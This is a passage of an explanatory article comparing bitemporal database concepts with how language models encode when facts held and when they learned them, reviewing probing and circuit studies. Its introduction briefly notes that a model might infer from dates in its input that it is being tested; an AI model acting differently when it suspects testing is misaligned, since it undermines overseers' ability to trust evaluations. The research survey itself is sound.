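# How language models represent when facts held and when they learned them

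## What two times belong to a fact, and what are their counterparts in a language model?

A temporal database stores facts along with when they were true. An ordinary database keeps only the current state, so when a town gets a new mayor, a clerk overwrites the old name and it is lost. Researchers found that one date per fact is not enough, so they distinguish two periods. A fact's valid time is the period during which it is true in the world, and its transaction time is the period during which the database holds it as its current record. The two often differ because people learn of changes late, enter them late, or get them wrong and correct them afterwards.

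Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also hold many facts that change. They learn these facts from text that people wrote over many years, up to the date when the developer stopped collecting it. People then use the model for months or years. The model might contain information about when a fact was true, when it learned the fact, both, or neither, and it might confuse the two times. Which of these is true affects whether a model can detect that its knowledge is out of date, what year it treats as the present, and whether it can infer from a date in its input that somebody is testing it.

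### Valid time and transaction time

*The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines the valid time of a fact as "the time when the fact is ...". It can be an instant, a period or several separate periods, and the user normally supplies it. Transaction time runs from when somebody stores the fact in the database until somebody deletes it. Deleting a fact here means that the system marks the entry as no longer current but does not erase it.

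Valid time may lie in the future (a clerk can enter today that B takes office next month), and anyone who finds a mistake in it may correct it. The system sets transaction time, which cannot be later than the present. Nobody may alter it afterwards, because that would falsify the history of the database. A table is bitemporal if the system maintains both times for its contents. Earlier authors had written "temporal", but that word was also used for anything to do with time. *Proposed Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Clifford and colleagues, 1993) explains that this confusion prompted the narrower term.

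Database researchers took time to define the distinction clearly. According to Jensen, Snodgrass and Soo, in *The TSQL2 Data Model*, the first academic treatment of time in databases was a dissertation by Frederick Brooks, which dealt only with valid time. By the early 1980s several groups had noticed that they needed two dates, which they gave different names, such as registration time and effective time, or physical time and logical time. Snodgrass and Ahn (1985), in *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases*, found that one of the usual tests for distinguishing the two did not work. The test says that the date of entry is independent of the application, while the date of effect depends on it. Their counterexample is a pay rise. If an office enters salary changes in batches once or twice a month, the date of entry depends on office routine, and the user has no say over the date the rise took effect.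 They kept a simpler criterion, whether a date describes reality or the representation of reality.

Their running example is a professor, Merrie, whose promotion took effect on 1 December 1982 but was entered in the database two weeks later. A system with transaction time alone gives Merrie's old rank for those two weeks, and nobody can correct it. A system with valid time alone gives the right rank once somebody has fixed the entry, but it keeps no record of the error. The following year, Snodgrass and Ahn, in *Temporal Databases*, compared the possible systems to the papers in an employee's drawer. An ordinary database is like the latest payslip, which shows only the present rank. Keeping transaction time is like keeping every payslip, written in indelible ink. Keeping valid time is like having one up-to-date résumé. A bitemporal database is like a pile of every résumé the person has written,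 each marked with the day of writing, so that a reader can see how the career looked at some past moment.

Few systems kept both times at first. In a survey of 23 data models by Jensen and colleagues, 14 kept only valid time, three kept only transaction time and six kept both. TSQL2, a proposed extension of the standard database language SQL, appeared in 1994, but the international standards body cancelled its project on temporal support in 2001. The SQL:2011 standard added both times under new names, "application time" for valid time and "system time" for transaction time. *Temporal Databases* (2019), a set of slides from the PostgreSQL conference PGCon, lists other pairs of names and describes the two times as "history of the thing" and "history of the database".

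### A mayor whose successor reaches the records late

Suppose A becomes mayor of a town in January 2019. A clerk records this the same month and enters "now" as the end of the term, since nobody knows when it will end. B takes over on 1 November 2023, but the clerk doesn't record the change until 10 January 2024. In the resulting bitemporal table below, a calendar date in an "until" column is the first day on which the entry no longer holds.

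| Row | Mayor | True from | True until | On record from | On record until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | January 2019 | now | January 2019 | 10 January 2024 |
| 2 | A | January 2019 | 1 November 2023 | 10 January 2024 | until changed |
| 3 | B | 1 November 2023 | now | 10 January 2024 | until changed |

The clerk's change on 10 January closed row 1 and added the other two. Row 1 remains and shows what the town had on record for five years.

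Using the table to find who was mayor on 1 December 2023 requires a second date, the one whose state of knowledge the questioner wants. Database users call this an as-of query. It first selects the rows that were on record on the second date, then finds the one among them whose valid time covers 1 December. As known on 15 December 2023, the answer is A, because only row 1 was on record and, with "now" standing for 15 December, it covers 1 December. As known on 1 February 2024, the answer is B, because rows 2 and 3 were on record by then and row 2 stops at 1 November, so row 3 covers 1 December.

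B actually held the office in mid-December, but the town's records at the time still showed A, which explains why the town sent A an official letter that week. A table needs both valid time and transaction time to give both answers. If it stores only valid time, the corrected table returns B whatever the second date is. If it stores only transaction time, it shows A in office until 10 January 2024, so its answer for December stays wrong.

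*On the Semantics of Transaction Time and Valid Time in Bitemporal Databases* (Clifford and Isakowitz, 1992) draws such histories as a grid, with transaction time running across and valid time running up. Each cell holds what the database had on record on the column's date about the row's date. Cells on the diagonal concern what was then the present, cells below it the past, and cells above it the future. The two answers about 1 December are in the same row but different columns, and the entry changes from A to B in the column for 10 January 2024.

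### Why "now" is troublesome in a record

With "now" as the end date, the clerk doesn't have to push the date forward every day. But "now" is a variable whose value depends on when somebody reads the table. Suppose somebody uses row 1 to check whether A is mayor on 1 December 2023. On 15 November the answer is no, because the row runs only to that day. On 15 December the answer is yes, although nobody has changed the row. Clifford, Dyreson and colleagues make the same point in *On the Semantics of “Now” in Databases* with a lecturer named Jane. If somebody asks whether Jane has a job on 11 July, the answer is "no" on 10 July and "yes" on 12 July.

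Clifford and Isakowitz write dbₜ for the stored contents at time t, and ⟦db⟧ₜ for what those contents mean to somebody who reads them at t. Typically, the contents stay the same from one time to the next but their meaning changes: dbₜ₊₁ = dbₜ while ⟦db⟧ₜ₊₁ ≠ ⟦db⟧ₜ.

A date in the far future is not a real substitute. SQL's largest date is about 8,000 years away, and a row with that end date means that A will be mayor for all that time. When A leaves, the clerk's correction contradicts the old entry, when it should refine it.

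An entry that runs to "now" is right only under what Clifford and colleagues call the punctuality assumption, that somebody enters every change by the time it takes effect. The town clerk entered the change 70 days late, so between 1 November and 10 January row 1 grew by one false day each day. Clifford and colleagues propose writing the known delay into the entry. If an office guarantees to enter changes within three days, its table is reliable up to three days ago, and for the days since then a reader can conclude only that the old entry possibly still holds.

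Row 1 can be misread in another way even after the clerk has closed it. If somebody reads it in June 2026 and sets "now" to June 2026, the row would mean that in December 2023 the town already had A on record as mayor for June 2026, which is absurd. Clifford and Isakowitz avoid this by tying the end of the valid time to the transaction time instead of the reader's date. For each day tt on which the row was on record, it covers only the valid days vt with vt ≤ tt. On their grid, the row fills a staircase below the diagonal instead of the whole rectangle that the naive reading would fill.

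Ordinary writing is full of such variables. The values of "the current mayor", "last year" and "recently" depend on the date of the page. A person reading an old newspaper checks the date and interprets these phrases accordingly. Language models learn from billions of pages containing such phrases, often without the dates.

### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, which can be treated here as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The output is a probability for each possible next token. To produce a whole answer, the computer repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the recipe again.

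In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the developer gathers a very large collection of web pages, books, articles and program code written at many different dates. Software cuts the documents into pieces of manageable length, shuffles them and feeds them to the network in batches. After each batch, it adjusts all the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Developers shuffle the pieces because a network trained on a long run of similar texts tends to shift its predictions towards them and lose some of what it learned before. Because of the shuffling, the network may well be trained on a page from 2023 before a page from 2009.

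The pre-trained network continues texts but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns it into an assistant by training it further on example prompts with good answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows. In this stage, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them (for example, by human preferences or by checking whether a program runs), and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

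After the developer releases the model, its weights no longer change in ordinary use. New information has to arrive in the input, as part of the user's question, as instructions that the developer places before it, or as search results. A developer can resume training on newer text and release a new version, but between versions the model is like the clerk's table when nobody is making entries. Its contents stay the same while the date on which people consult it gets later.

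Researchers can find out what a model has learned about time by asking it questions and grading the answers, or by examining its internal computations. As a model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A list of, say, 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and texts that the model treats alike tend to lie close together in that space. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict one property of the text from that point. The researcher collects activations h for texts whose property is known, for example sentences about events before and after 2000, and fits a direction w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive for one group and negative for the other. The researcher then tests whether the same w and b correctly sort sentences that were not used in the fitting.

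If a probe succeeds, a weighted sum can extract the information from the activations, but the model may not use that information when it answers. To show that it does, researchers have to alter the activations along w and see whether the answers change. The probe may also have picked up a different property from the intended one, as when a probe for "after 2000" detects talk about smartphones. Probes can target the time of learning as well as the time of the events. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that activations linearly encode how recently a model trained on something.

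### Five times that matter for a model

A database needs two times for each fact, but for a language model it is useful to distinguish five. Suppose a local newspaper runs an article about B, the new mayor, and the article ends up in a model's training data.

| Time | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid time | When the fact is true in the world | B is mayor from 1 November 2023 |
| Publication date | When somebody wrote the document | The article dates from 12 January 2024 |
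| Training order | Where the document comes in the sequence of training | A third of the way through pre-training |
| Knowledge cutoff | The date after which the model has no training data | June 2024 |
| Present date | The date on which somebody uses the model | 3 March 2026 |

Valid time means the same for a model as for a database, because it is a property of the fact, not of the system that stores it. Training order is the nearest counterpart of transaction time, since both concern when the information went in. The publication date resembles a third kind of time that Snodgrass and Ahn call user-defined time, which is a date the system stores but does not interpret, such as the day a committee approved Merrie's promotion. Training software likewise processes "12 January 2024" at the top of an article as ordinary tokens.

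The knowledge cutoff is like the day of the clerk's last entry. Developers usually state a cutoff, but the one researchers measure from a model's answers can differ. The present date is like the moment when somebody queries the table, and it determines what "now" means. A database gets this date from the computer's clock, but a model has no clock, so unless the input includes the date, the model has to estimate it from what its training suggests about when it is likely to be in use.

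### Where the comparison with a database breaks down

The most basic difference is that a model stores no timestamps. The training software may log which batch it processed at which step, but that log stays with the developer, and no part of the network is designed to hold a date. If a model does carry information about when it learned something, that information is a by-product of how its weights changed, and experiments are needed to show whether it exists. Engineers can connect an AI agent to a bitemporal store, but that database is separate from the model and doesn't change its weights.

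A model also has no separate rows. The clerk's entry of 10 January closed one identifiable record. When a network trains on the article about B, the update changes weights that also serve thousands of other facts, and nothing marks "A is mayor" as superseded. Five years of articles calling A the mayor and a few months of articles naming B all change the same weights, and the model's answer depends on the number of articles on each side, their wording and the cues in the question. Because there are no separate rows, a fact in a model also has no single moment of entry. If four hundred documents mention that A is mayor, the model trains on that fact four hundred times, at points scattered throughout pre-training.

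Because the documents are shuffled, the model does not encounter them in the order they were written. In a database, transaction times only increase, so a later entry reflects a later belief. In pre-training, an article from 2024 that names B may come up before one from 2020 that names A, so trusting whichever came last would pick the wrong mayor about as often as the right one. Training order follows the calendar only at a coarser scale. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come after pre-training, many developers reserve selected documents for the end of pre-training, and a developer who updates an old model trains it on newer text last.

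The five times are also hard to tell apart in the data because some of them are correlated. Jensen, Snodgrass and Soo call valid time and transaction time orthogonal, meaning that either can vary without the other, but they add that the two are correlated in most applications. If every fact is recorded the instant it becomes true, the two times coincide and the database is called "degenerate". The correlation is looser in text. Apart from plans and forecasts, people write about an event only after it has happened, and they write most about recent events. A probe that appears to read the publication date off a model's activations may therefore be reading the valid time of the events in the text, and the reverse is just as possible. Separating them requires cases in which the times differ, such as a fact about 1950 that a model meets at the very end of its training, or a change of mayor that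 is reported ten weeks late.

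## Do models represent the period in which a fact held?

Each row of the town clerk's table gives the start and end of a mayor's term. A language model may have learned such valid times from the many hints in its training text about who held which office when.

### Facts that expire

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, described an effect they called averaging, in which a model trained on many years of text without dates splits its probability between conflicting answers. For example, the basketball player LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers in some articles and for the Lakers in others, so the model has little confidence in either team. They also expected such a model to do badly on years with few documents in its training data, and to stay confident about facts that had probably changed since its training.

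Their remedy was to put a string such as "year: 2014" in front of each training sentence, taking the year from the news article's publication date. The network itself stayed the same, but it learned P(y | x, t), the probability of some missing words y given the surrounding text x and the year t, whereas an ordinary model learns P(y | x).

To test this, they used the public database Wikidata to build TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank queries whose answers change between 2010 and 2020. For example, the correct answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. They then trained the same network in three ways on news from 2010 to 2018. The scores below are F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

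| Training | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no dates | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| One model, year prefixes | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The prefix helped only slightly, and it did not help the smallest version of the network at all. Individual errors show the effect more clearly. Asked for the head of the British government in 2011, the model without dates answered Theresa May, who took office five years later, while the model with prefixes answered David Cameron. For Rahm Emanuel's position in 2010, the model without dates answered mayor of Chicago, and the model with prefixes answered White House chief of staff. The model without dates often gave the answer that was most prominent across its whole training period.

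Prefixes also made the model easier to update. Dhingra and colleagues continued its training on an equal mixture of 2019 and older news, and after 10,000 steps it matched a model trained from scratch for 300,000 steps. The model without prefixes also learned the 2019 facts but lost some of the older ones.

Dhingra and colleagues point out that a publication date only roughly approximates valid time, because articles also cover history and future plans. But only 3.9% of the sentences in their news data mention a year between 2010 and 2018, so for most of the others, the prefix was the only year available.

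### Comparing right dates with wrong ones

In 2025 several groups tested how much ordinary models had learned about valid times. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, ran 18 models on TimeStress, a set of 2,003 well-known facts that lasted longer than three years and ended before 2021. For each fact they wrote a question with its answer and put different dates in front of it. "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama" is correct, and the same text with 1998 is not. They didn't ask the model to choose. Instead, they computed the probability it gave to the answer after each date, and the model won the comparison if

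P(Obama | question, 2011) > P(Obama | question, 1998).

An average fact has 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones. The dates are years, months or single days, and each comparison pairs a right date with a wrong one of the same precision. Guessing would be right in half the comparisons, and the top five models were right in between 72% and 83%. On average, the probability of the answer was highest for dates inside the fact's period and fell gradually outside it. The models evidently associate many facts with roughly the right period.

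Ammar Khodja and colleagues also counted the facts for which a model won every comparison. In their preprint, the best model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights, did so for only 6% of facts. The August 2025 workshop version gives the best result as 11%. A single error, even a near miss, is enough to fail this test, but some of the errors were large. For facts on which a model won at least 95% of its comparisons, 9% of the wrong dates that beat a right one were at least three times the length of the fact's period away from its midpoint. For an eight-year presidency such as Obama's, that is at least 24 years, an error that a person who knew when he was president would not make.

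Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, built TDBench, a benchmark whose questions are generated from temporal databases. The tables record when each fact held (valid time) but not when it was entered in the database (transaction time). The software uses a rule of the database, such as that a country and a role determine one name at any given moment, to identify which column can supply an answer. It then writes a database query with a condition on time, for example that the term ended before a certain date. It runs the query to get the correct answer, and GPT-4o translates the query into English. The conditions cover all 13 possible relations between two periods, such as one containing the other or ending as the other begins.

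Kim and colleagues graded both the answers that models gave and the dates they gave in support. On questions about current facts from Wikipedia, eight models gave the right answer 57% of the time on average, but the right answer with the right date only 35% of the time. One model correctly named the king of Sweden but gave the wrong start date for his reign. On questions about same-sex marriage laws, the averages were 84% and 41%. A model can therefore correctly name the current holder of a position without being able to give the date they took it up, perhaps because recent text mentions that person so often.

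### When the answer ignores the year

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the typical failure. A Mistral model with 7 billion weights answered correctly that Nawaz Sharif was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, but it gave the same answer for 1995, 2010 and 1970. Wallat and colleagues suggest that the model favours a popular answer over the one that fits the year, much as the model without dates favoured Theresa May.

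To see how much the year matters in general, they tested six models on altered versions of 3,000 questions about news from the *New York Times* archive, each of which originally ended in a year. Moving the year to the front of the question improved scores by 0.6% to 4.8%. Removing it reduced the number of correct answers by 40% to 48%, so the models still got more than half as many right. That isn't always a fault, since many news questions have only one sensible answer whatever the year.

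The same ambiguity affects their test with a shifted year. Changing the year by ten made the models give the original answer 44% to 70% less often. That is correct behaviour when the question is who held an office, but a helpful model might well overlook a wrong year in a question about which prize Hemingway won. The reported scores for shifts of one year and ten years are also identical for five of the six models, which may be a copying error. The test confirms that the year affects many answers, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often models wrongly ignore it.

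### Decoding a date from activations

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone what it does with a date internally. Saying that a model "represents" time can mean that researchers can decode a date from its activations, that it uses the date when it answers, or that it stores a start and end date for each fact. The first could be true of a model without the other two.

There is good evidence that some dates can be decoded from a model's activations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that models represent time linearly, so that a weighted sum of activations indicates a date. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) built on this result by looking for a longer chronology, from Old English to modern English and from ancient to modern Chinese. They told a model to write like somebody from a given era, gave it the same tasks for every era, and averaged its activations for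 each one. They then subtracted the modern era's average from each older era's average to get a direction in activation space for that older era.

When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, the four eras lay in chronological order along a curve, and the curves for English and Chinese had similar shapes. They then added the direction for an era to the activations while the model was answering a modern question. Asked how to live a good life, a model with 14 billion weights replied in Old English or with the "thou" and "shalt" of Shakespeare's time, depending on the era. The content of the answers changed too, though imperfectly. With their best method for this model, about 26% of the people and things it mentioned still came from after the intended era.

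These directions fall well short of representing valid times. Modern English, as An and colleagues define it, runs from 1700 to the present, so George Washington and Barack Obama fall in the same era. Style is also hard to separate from time. When An and colleagues removed the part of the direction that matched differences in style, the model mentioned more things from later periods if the target was the oldest era, but not if it was a more recent one. An era of writing is also closer to a publication date than to valid time, since somebody in 1600 could write about ancient Rome. Researchers who probe for dates also have to rule out training order as an explanation.

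### Which parts of a model carry the year

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) interfered with models' attention heads to test whether the models use a date. Each layer contains many of these heads. At each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point and brings in information mainly from those with high weights. In the prompt "In 2009, the president of South Korea was", attention has to carry information about the year to the last word, where the model produces a name.

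Park and colleagues located the relevant heads in four steps:

1. They wrote prompts about facts that change, such as presidents, company heads and athletes' teams, for the years 1999, 2004 and 2009.
2. For each connection e between parts of the network, they estimated how much the right answer o depends on it. With subject s, relation r and time T, the score is log p(o | s, r, T) with the connection in place minus log p(o | s, r, T) without it. They kept the connections that scored above a threshold. What remains is a circuit, a small part of the network that does much of the work for that prompt.
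3. They built circuits in the same way for facts that don't change, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit or the value of a Roman numeral.
4. They looked for heads that appeared in almost all the circuits for dated facts and in none of the others.

In a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, two heads met this condition, one in layer 15 and one in layer 18. Park and colleagues call them temporal heads. They also found one in each of two other models, then switched the heads off by setting their output to zero. The table below gives average percentages for dated and undated facts, and its last column gives F1 on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

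| Model | Dated facts | Undated facts | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The damage was largely confined to dated facts. The models still named people who had been president of South Korea, but they more often gave the president from the wrong year, especially near a change of office. The heads also responded, though more weakly, to indirect dates such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they don't just detect four-digit numbers.

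In the opposite experiment, they recorded a head's output on prompts with a certain year that the model answered correctly. They then multiplied this output by 1, 3 or 6 and added it at the position of the year in a prompt that the model got wrong. In one case the answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president that year. When they tried this with every head in Llama 2, the temporal head in layer 18 corrected the most answers. This "editing" doesn't change the weights, so it lasts only while the recorded output is being added. It changes which of several known facts the model retrieves and does not teach it a new one.

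These experiments show that the heads contribute to dated recall, but other parts of the model must contribute too. Without the heads, Llama 2 lost only about a seventh of its score on dated facts, and Phi-3-mini about a quarter. The circuits for dated facts also reproduced the full model's performance poorly, scoring 55 out of 100 on average. Park and colleagues could not apply their method fully to newer designs such as Llama 3.

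### How the year selects an answer

Two studies from 2026 explained more of the mechanism. Besides attention heads, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes one token at a time. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) replaced MLPs with transcoders, which imitate an MLP's output but have many more units, only a few of them active at once. These units, called features, are easier to interpret than the MLP's own. In a small Gemma model, Govindan and colleagues found 31 features active on the year in every dated prompt, and others active only for a particular year.

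Reversing the 31 general features made the model prefer the answer it would give to a question about the most recent holder. For 2020, the probability of that answer minus the probability of the dated answer rose from −0.052 to +0.036. Reversing 31 random features left the difference at −0.050. The result resembles the failure with the Pakistani prime minister, in that the model returns to a default once the signal from the year is gone.

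Some of the features for particular years responded to topics, such as the coronavirus pandemic or the names of politicians. A probe for dates could therefore detect these topics rather than the year itself.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, give the most complete account so far of how the year in a prompt determines a model's answer. They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on prompts of the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". To make sure the model was using the year, they kept only cases in which it gave different, correct answers for at least two years.

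They found that information about the year reaches the answer by two routes. The first goes through the name. When they prevented the name's tokens from attending to the year, the right answer became less probable, with most of the effect coming from the early and middle layers. The second goes directly from the year to the last token of the prompt, and blocking it had an effect from the middle layers onwards.

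To test how the year affects a model's representation of a name, the researchers ran the model on two prompts that differed only in the year, then copied the activations at the last token of the name from one run into the other. For example, they copied the activations for "Ronaldo" from the 2010 prompt into the 2020 prompt. Across the facts they tested, this raised the score of the answer for the first prompt's year, lowered the score of the answer for the second prompt's year, and barely changed the scores of answers for other years.

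Most of the effect of the copied activations is specific to the subject. Niwa and colleagues estimated a general marker for "2010" from other subjects, and it produced at most about a quarter of the effect. By the middle layers, the model has turned the name into something like "Ronaldo as of 2010", which already favours the answer "Real Madrid".

On the direct route, the last token picks up the year, and MLPs in the upper layers convert it into a preference for one answer. Transferring only this signal from one run to the other accounted for 37% to 49% of the difference between the two years' answers. The effects of the two routes are roughly additive, and most queries use both. More of the effect goes through the name for political offices, and directly to the last token for sports teams. Because the computation is spread over so many parts, it is less surprising that removing one or two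 temporal heads left most dated recall intact.

So models do use the date in a prompt, at least when they answer correctly. Niwa and colleagues studied only cases that the models answered correctly, and only English prompts that begin with a year. Their results therefore explain how models use the year when they succeed, but not how often they succeed. If the prompt contains no year, the model needs some other representation of the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) investigates this through verb tense.

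### Does a model store a start and an end?

A model could do all of this without storing an interval. It could have many separate links of different strengths between a name, an office and a year, and give the answer with the strongest link. If it instead stored Obama's presidency as a start and an end, it should treat all dates between them alike, including single months and days. It should also be able to give the dates of his presidency whenever it can identify the president in 2011.

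Models often fail on both counts. In TimeStress, when one of the five most robust models got every comparison right for a fact at one date precision, such as whole years, it failed to do so at another precision in 38% of cases. Adding "May" to "2011" can change a model's result even though it doesn't change whether Obama was president. The gradual fall in probability outside a fact's period also looks more like links of varying strength than like an interval. However, Ammar Khodja and colleagues averaged it over all facts and models, which would blur any sharp edges.

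Wallat and colleagues tested the second expectation by reversing questions. For example, they asked who was the American president in 2005, and then when Bush was president. Models failed the reversed form of 47% to 68% of the questions they had answered correctly in the first form. GPT-4 answered 31% correctly in the first form and only 17% in both. Such failures don't prove that the dates are missing, because a model may store them in a form that works in only one direction. A table would differ, because the same row could be used to answer both questions.

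Models do seem to have some information about when facts began and ended. In TimeStress, they gave much higher probabilities to the years in which a fact began or ended than to wrong years, even though the fact held for only part of those first and last years. Ammar Khodja and colleagues suspect this is because people write a lot about elections, transfers and resignations when they happen. If so, the models may have learned the start and the end as separate news events, without joining them into a period.

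On TDBench, Kim and colleagues found that models handled conditions on the start of a period better than conditions on its end, and had the most trouble when they needed both. However, the models were given the relevant database rows, so the test measured how well they apply dates they can read, not which dates they remember.

More recent work on outdated knowledge does use exact intervals. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) records each fact as a list of holders with start and end dates, (h, t_start, t_end), and checks a model's answers to 3,511 queries against these lists. An answer may match the current holder, a past holder or nobody on the list. But the intervals are in the answer key, and the test doesn't show whether the model stores them too. A correct answer for one date shows that the model connects that date with the right person, which it could do using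 either a stored interval or a set of separate links. To show that a model stores an end date, researchers would have to locate it inside the model, move it by two years, and check that the answers for those two years change together while the others stay the same.

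## Do models represent when they learned a fact?

A model that names the right president for 2011 may carry no information about when it learned the name. To find out, researchers need a model whose training order they know and facts it can't have learned earlier. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger met both conditions in *Fresh in memory* and found that a model's activations carry a signal that follows training order. It is less clear what the signal measures, and nobody has shown that a model uses it when answering ordinary questions.

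### Six stages with a known order

The experiment gave an invented name, such as "sjdhf", to each of 16,000 famous people in a database. A pre-trained model has processed many pages about Cleopatra but none about "sjdhf", so anything it connects with the invented name must come from the new training. The training examples were 64,000 short questions and answers, four for each person, such as "When was sjdhf born?" followed by "1st century BC".

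The researchers split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on one group after another, going through each group's examples five times. The groups differed only in their place in the sequence, so each should contain a similar mix of ancient and modern lives. A difference between the stages would then reflect training order rather than when the facts held, but only an experiment that varies the two independently could show whether a model represents them separately.

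Next, they asked the finished model about the invented names in a form not used in training, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations before it answered. For each stage k, they averaged the activations over that stage's names to get a point cₖ. They compared the six points along one axis, the difference c₁ − c₆ averaged over several runs and prompts.

This choice of axis separates the first and last stages, but it doesn't determine where the other four fall. They fell between the two in the order of training, nearly on a straight line. The same happened in four separate runs with different names, including two runs that weren't used to choose the axis. An axis drawn from stages 5 and 6 alone also put the earlier stages in order. The lines from the four runs were roughly parallel, which would be odd if each run had created its own direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues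 therefore suspect that the direction already existed in the pre-trained model.

The averages formed a neat line even though the individual names overlapped heavily. To test how well a single name's stage could be identified from its activations, the researchers trained linear probes to tell two stages apart, using 80% of the names for training and the other 20% for testing. Stages far apart in training were easier to distinguish than neighbouring stages, and stages 5 and 6 were easier to distinguish than stages 1 and 2. The table gives the probes' accuracy at distinguishing the first stage from the last, where guessing would score 50%.

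| Model and training | Probe accuracy, stage 1 against stage 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, random strings as names | over 90% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" as names | about 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with LoRA | about 85% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, all groups mixed from the start | 50% |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect also appeared in three Qwen2.5 models. It did not depend on repetition, since the probes did just as well when the model saw each training example only once. The probes scored 50% on a model that had not gone through the fine-tuning, so the names alone don't indicate the training stage.

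### What moves a group along the line?

A group's position on the line could represent how recently the model trained on it, how much the model trained on it, how confident the model is about it, or how familiar its names are. These are usually correlated. A network partly forgets old material, so it is likely to be most confident about the names it trained on most recently.

Recency has the most direct support. After the sixth stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues added a seventh, in which they trained the model again on one of the earlier groups. That group moved to the most recent end of the line, whereas it should have stayed where it was if the line recorded when the model first learned a name. Groups that had come after it sometimes moved with it, and their order reversed. Training on old material again changes its apparent date and can disturb the apparent dates of other material, which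 can't happen to transaction times in a database.

Recency alone cannot explain the order of the groups, because the order survived further training on mixed data. After the six stages, they trained the model for another 30 epochs on all the data shuffled together. By the end, the model had trained on every group equally recently, so a pure record of the latest exposure should have put all six at the same point. The groups moved closer together but kept their original order. New probes still distinguished stage 1 from stage 6 with about 63% accuracy for the random strings and 60% for the phrases.

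The researchers suggest that some of the difference remains because nothing in the training objective rewards removing a harmless difference. The line may instead represent the average time of all exposures, but then the differences should have kept shrinking as the mixed training continued, and the accuracy stayed almost flat after the first few epochs.

The amount of training matters too. When one stage lasted 15 epochs instead of five, its group moved further towards the recent end. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a parallel in pre-training, where how linearly a model encodes a relation, such as the one between France and Paris, is closely connected with how often the two terms occur together in the training data. But the amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because every group in the main experiment received the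 same amount and the groups still lined up in order.

The two readings could be combined if the line measures how much of the training is left after forgetting. This would fit the repeated stage, the longer stage and the original order, though it doesn't obviously explain why the order survived 30 epochs of equal treatment. It also implies that a 30-epoch stage followed by a three-epoch stage would appear in the wrong order. The researchers expect such a reversal if the difference is large enough, but they didn't test it.

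To see whether the probes were merely detecting confidence, they measured 13 properties of each example in a model trained in two stages. Six described the activations, such as their overall size, and seven described the model's output, such as how evenly it spread probability over the possible next tokens. For each set of properties, they sorted the examples into bins by all the properties in the set at once and kept equal numbers of examples from each stage in every bin. Then they trained new probes on the remaining examples.

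Probes get worse with less training data, so the researchers compared these probes with others trained on random samples of the same size. Matching the properties lowered accuracy more than random sampling did at only two of the last ten token positions. At one position, activations from the two stages had the same average size, and a probe was still about 70% accurate. The researchers also had the model write 20 continuations from each position and matched the stages on how uncertain and varied these were. This lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most of the positions. Confidence evidently contributes to the signal, but none of these measures accounts for most of it. The researchers acknowledge that the measures may miss some other form of confidence.

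The remaining possibility is that the line represents familiarity. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also examined the model after each stage, while some groups were still to come. Groups it had not yet trained on lay at one end of the line, the latest group lay at the other, and older groups were in between. They then drew a new axis from groups the model had never seen to groups it had, without using the order of the stages, and this axis also put the stages in order. A graded familiarity signal could produce that order, but a yes-or-no signal for "seen" could not, because by the end the model has seen all six groups.

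### Known and unknown names

Other researchers had already found that models represent whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They searched the models' activations with sparse autoencoders, whose units, like those of transcoders, are easier to interpret.

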